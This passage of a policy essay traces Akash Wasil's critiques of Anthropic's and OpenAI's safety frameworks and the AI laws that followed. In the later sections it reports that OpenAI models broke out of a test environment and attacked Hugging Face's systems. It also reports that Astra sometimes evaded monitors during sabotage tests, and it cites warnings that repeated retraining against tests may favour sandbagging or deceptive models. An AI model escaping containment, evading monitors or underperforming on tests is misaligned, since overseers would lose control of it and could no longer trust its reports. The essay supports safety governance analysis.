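California's SB 1047 soon tested Anthropic's position. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support it if legislators sharply narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and relied more on liability afterwards. Under its proposal, the quality of a company's own safety plan would help determine whether the company had been careful enough. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic told Governor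 Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Wasil's argument predicts the request to give more weight to company plans and less to state enforcement. The argument fits less well with the later letter, in which a company that already had a framework cautiously favoured a binding law. OpenAI opposed the same bill.

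### The laws that followed

Since 2025, three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI, and the European Union has published a code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. The three laws and the code all draw on company safety frameworks.

| Measure | What it took from company frameworks | What it added | Did it move the burden of proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | A published framework with risk thresholds and safeguards | Fines for breaking one's own framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Hardly: the company explains itself but needs nobody's agreement |
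| New York, RAISE Act (2025, in force from January 2027) | Much the same | Incident reports within 72 hours | Hardly |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Much the same | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Perhaps, depending on what auditors must check |
| EU code of practice (2025) | A framework with risk tiers, tests and safeguards | A report to regulators justifying the decision to release a model | Largely, though companies propose their own limits |

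SB 53 made the previously voluntary frameworks a legal requirement for large developers, which must publish a framework, follow it, and give reasons for any material change. This partly addresses Wasil's complaint that companies could revise their promises at will. But companies still write the promises themselves, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments to follow. The hypothetical model described earlier would be legal to release in California as long as the company followed its framework and published a summary of its risk assessment.

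New York came closer to the outcome Wasil feared. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, which was itself based on company policies. However, industry lobbying and the wish for consistent state laws may explain the change just as well, and the amendments drew on company policies only indirectly, through California's law.

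The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit puts the burden of proof on the developer if the auditor has to be satisfied that the risks are acceptable, but not if the auditor only confirms that the company followed its own safety framework.

The EU code goes furthest, because companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send regulators their justification. The invented model would be hard to justify, because its clean results come from poorly understood tests. Signing is optional, and Meta declined, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies whether or not a company signs. The code is the best evidence against Wasil's fourth premise, because regulators adopted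 the structure of the company frameworks without the presumption that scaling may continue.

Karnofsky's 2026 account of the policies' purpose supports both sides. He had hoped that company practices would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and that they might be the best available if it was weak. Looking back, he found that much of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close consisted of a requirement to have something like an RSP. He knew of nothing close to passing that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He wrote that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do.

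That is the mechanism Hubinger predicted, and the result is roughly what Wasil feared, at least in the United States. Karnofsky thinks he overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. If he is right, a stricter law was never politically possible, so the frameworks didn't displace one. Wasil argued in 2023 that policymakers' willingness depends partly on what companies and experts ask for. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 offers little support for Wasil's view, since his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that company policies were already enough.

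Wasil's and Karnofsky's views on what a good law would look like are now closer than they used to be. Karnofsky wrote that if governments asked him today what would keep the risks low, he would describe an FDA-inspired system in which developers have to make the case that their models are safe enough.

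## His praise for OpenAI's framework and the changes he asked labs to make

Wasil reviewed OpenAI's beta framework on LessWrong in January 2024, a month after it came out. He still thought voluntary commitments would be insufficient, but he focused on what OpenAI's preparedness team had done well and what it could realistically change. To his surprise, he liked the framework better than Anthropic's.

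### What he liked

Much of his praise was for how OpenAI communicated. He thought "preparedness framework" was an excellent name because it makes readers ask what there is to prepare for, and because it doesn't assume that companies can scale responsibly. He also found the text easy to follow. Anthropic's policy seemed more corporate to him, with its main points sometimes hidden behind material meant to show that the company was serious.

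He was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find OpenAI's document much clearer, though he conceded that this might only be his own taste. He said one could test this by giving policymakers an hour with each document and then asking them to summarise its concrete points. He told readers who thought he was making too much of style that policymakers often have ten or more priorities and skim what they read, as was true of the congressional staffers he had met the year before.

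OpenAI had labelled the framework a beta, asked for feedback and given an email address for it. Wasil admitted that he couldn't tell whether the company would use the feedback well or was just good at making people like him feel that it would, but he gave the team the benefit of the doubt.

Wasil praised OpenAI for being relatively concrete about what would make it pause. He liked the sample evaluations, such as one in which biologists with PhDs try to write instructions for developing a dangerous pathogen, with and without the model's help. The model counts as low risk if its help makes no difference. Many of the other examples have an "X%" where the pass mark should be, so they would only partly meet the standard of concreteness he had applied to Anthropic.

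He thought the four risk levels showed what OpenAI would find unacceptable and how it expected the dangers to grow. He also praised the emergency procedures, which he hoped governments would copy. OpenAI routed urgent warnings through its Safety Advisory Group, a body of staff from across the company, whose chair would then coordinate with the leadership. He described this fast track differently, as letting the preparedness team take a warning straight to the company's leaders. The advisory group would also call for safety drills at least once a year.

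Two other early reviews were favourable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the name and said the document had exceeded his expectations. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, listed several improvements over Anthropic's policy. Both welcomed OpenAI's plan to test at every doubling of effective compute, compared with every fourfold rise at Anthropic. SaferAI pointed out that models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute, so a risk could plausibly change over a threefold rise or less. Wasil didn't discuss the testing interval.

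### The changes he asked for

OpenAI rated each danger separately, and Wasil worried that the company could train one dangerous skill out of a model and then call the model safe. He argued that if a model can design new biological weapons, its general scientific reasoning may be dangerously strong, so the developer should add safeguards even after suppressing that skill. He preferred Anthropic's approach here because he took its safety levels to reflect general capability. He suggested that OpenAI keep its categories and add similar levels.

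Wasil's reading was generous to Anthropic, which had also defined ASL-3 by two particular abilities. But Anthropic's policy did have an advantage on this point, because training a model to refuse harmful requests would not lower the model's safety level. OpenAI's rules on release and further development depended on a model's score after safeguards.

Wasil also wanted to know which safeguards would be enough. Under a lenient standard, OpenAI could fine-tune a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer trick it into helping with biological weapons. Under a strict one, it could stop until it understood much better how its models worked and had strong evidence that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He asked OpenAI to give examples of sufficient safeguards and to admit where it didn't yet know. He particularly wanted the company to rule out training a model against the tests until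 it passed.

He had reason to worry about OpenAI's beta framework because OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the same evaluations on the protected model. SaferAI warned that if a developer keeps restarting training from the last checkpoint until the model passes, the changes may be shallow. It said the process may also favour models that perform worse in tests than in real use, including deceptive ones.

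Wasil had another concern about the "high" threshold for autonomy, which a model reached if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI could not release such a model but could use it internally. Wasil saw a substantial chance that internal use would speed up research enough to cause an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving themselves. He asked OpenAI to lower the threshold or explain how it would keep the process under control. Mowshowitz also thought the threshold was too high and would have wanted to halt development once a model reached it.

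Wasil cited Anthropic's ASL-3 security promise as a good example of how to address model theft, although he had criticised its wording three months earlier. He wanted OpenAI to be able to protect its models from non-state thieves before it built a model rated "high", and from states before it built one rated "critical". For models rated "high" in autonomy, he wanted protection against states at the "high" level too.

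He suggested a new section on protecting model weights, but OpenAI's beta framework already had one on "asset protection". In it, OpenAI promised stronger security by the time a model reached "high" risk, without specifying which attackers it should stop. SaferAI wanted the protection one level earlier than Wasil did, so that only state-backed thieves could steal a "medium" model and nobody, not even a state spending billions, could steal a "high" one.

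He also wanted labs to hold emergency drills once a month, or at least five times a year to begin with, so that staff would gain experience before a real crisis. Finally, he hoped that preparedness teams at OpenAI and other labs would write recommendations for governments, and that companies would argue loudly for policies such as licensing or a duty to share certain test results.

### The veto and the objection to it

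In the beta version of OpenAI's framework, only the board could overrule the company's leadership. Wasil wanted the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the preparedness team to each be able to block a model's development or deployment. He thought that if either saw an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, that was a good reason not to go ahead, even if the chief executive disagreed.

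He credited the idea to Mowshowitz, who went further. Mowshowitz wanted the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board all to sign off on a risky step, and each to have a "big red button" for emergencies. He compared the existing arrangement to the space shuttle Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not stop.

A commenter on Wasil's post replied that a veto changes who gets the job, because a company may appoint someone more cautious and independent to a post that only gives advice than to one that can stop a launch. An adviser who spots problems and has to persuade people may then be more useful than a more compliant person who has a veto but never spots any problems.

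This is a strong objection to the version Wasil proposed, because OpenAI's leaders appointed both the members and the chair of the advisory group that was supposed to restrain them. The objection is weaker if someone else makes the appointments. SaferAI's suggestion of adding outsiders to the group might help, but only if the leaders didn't choose them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. No third version is on the public record, although the company promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework. The table therefore compares Wasil's requests with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and with steps the company announced in 2026, mostly for a model called Astra.

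| Wasil's request | April 2025 framework | Steps announced in 2026 | Did OpenAI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a dangerous skill as a sign of general capability | Separate skills still set the level, but training a model to refuse no longer lowers it | Monitoring of training and tests with tools for all models above a general capability level | Partly |
| Say which safeguards would suffice | Examples for "High"; for "Critical", halt development until OpenAI has specified them | Safeguards for a "Critical" model | Partly |
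| Lower the "high" autonomy threshold or control internal use | A new threshold for self-improvement, which triggers only security controls | An alignment check before internal use | Partly |
| Give two safety officials a veto | Leadership can decide without the advisory group | No veto announced | No |
| Protect weights against specified attackers | A list of security controls, with no level of attacker specified | Encryption and stricter isolation | Partly |
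| Hold drills at least five times a year | Drills "deprioritized" | Continuous simulated attacks on research systems | No |
| Make recommendations to governments | General promises to help improve policy on biological and cyber risks | A call for safety documentation before further training | Barely |

OpenAI may have made these changes without Wasil's help. It thanked external researchers in general when it announced the rewrite but didn't mention him, and other reviewers had asked for several of the same changes.

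The rewrite followed his advice most closely on safeguards. OpenAI called its old method of re-running capability tests on the protected model "flawed" and set out separate ways of checking each safeguard. It also said it didn't yet know what safeguards would be enough at the "Critical" level, which is the kind of admission he had wanted. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found the standard for "High" very vague. OpenAI promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without specifying how sure it had to be.

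The same reviewer thought the new self-improvement threshold was low enough. A model reaches it by helping each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would as an assistant. But the reviewer wished that reaching it would also trigger protections against a misaligned model inside the company, as only the cybersecurity category clearly did.

OpenAI also removed some of what Wasil had praised. It cut the four levels to two because "low" and "medium" had played no part in its decisions, though it kept the fast track. In the beta, OpenAI had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations. The 2025 version calls for outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is available. In its review, AI Lab Watch considered this weaker but more honest, because it believed OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

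### Astra and the missing standard

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the rule for "Critical" models for the first time. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

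The company did slow down. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped Astra work that didn't meet its new security rules and held back its largest planned training run, while smaller training runs continued. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

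OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great, which is evidence that a framework can slow a company down. But less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI had set the standard for a "Critical" model and decided that Astra met it. Anthropic's old promise to define ASL-4 had the same weakness, because it also left the company to set the standard later.

The published results show why Wasil wanted the standard in advance. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful cyber help in tests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while Sol without its usual protections tried in 56% of cases. These are large improvements, but the announcement doesn't give the score Astra needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes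 evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

The Hugging Face attack was the sort of fast-moving emergency that drills are meant to prepare people for, but it is not good evidence that more drills would have prevented it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity by default if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Drills would be a natural way to practise this.

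It is also less clear now who would hold one of the vetoes Wasil wanted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Either way, several senior people are responsible for the separate risks, so if a single official held the veto, it would probably have to be the head of safety.

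In late September 2026, OpenAI moved towards the burden of proof that Wasil favours. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company treated full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. It was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

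### Where staff can take their concerns

In May 2024, Wasil asked an Anthropic employee where a colleague could take serious concerns about how the company was applying its policy, or about a model that might threaten national or global security. The employee thought this was more a question for governments. US financial and tax regulators run whistleblower programmes regardless of what companies say they allow, and the employee liked the idea of a similar programme at the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But the employee saw no clear reason for a government to get involved when a private organisation broke a voluntary commitment.

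Wasil agreed that governments should take this up, and thought Anthropic and other labs could help them get better at detecting and understanding AI risks. He wanted a channel for reporting AI-related national security risks, whether or not a company had broken a promise, and was less interested in one for reporting broken company policies. He guessed that existing whistleblower programmes were the best option for now, but wasn't sure their staff knew enough about AI to recognise an important warning and pass it on.

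His distinction matters because a company can follow a weak policy and still build something dangerous. If officials accept only reports of broken promises, an employee who sees that danger has no way to report it to them.

California's SB 53 closes much of this gap. It protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The protections cover only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may fall outside them. They also don't ensure that the official who receives a report will understand it.

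Wasil also supported having an outside auditor judge company policies that the public cannot see. The auditor could assess sensitive material, such as security plans, without the company having to publish it.

Both companies have since brought in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

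These arrangements come close to what Wasil supported, especially at Anthropic, where the access is broader. Their main weakness is that they are voluntary. METR is also not a complete outsider, since it advised Anthropic on its first policy. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but METR cannot order Anthropic to change its behaviour, as a regulator can with a bank.
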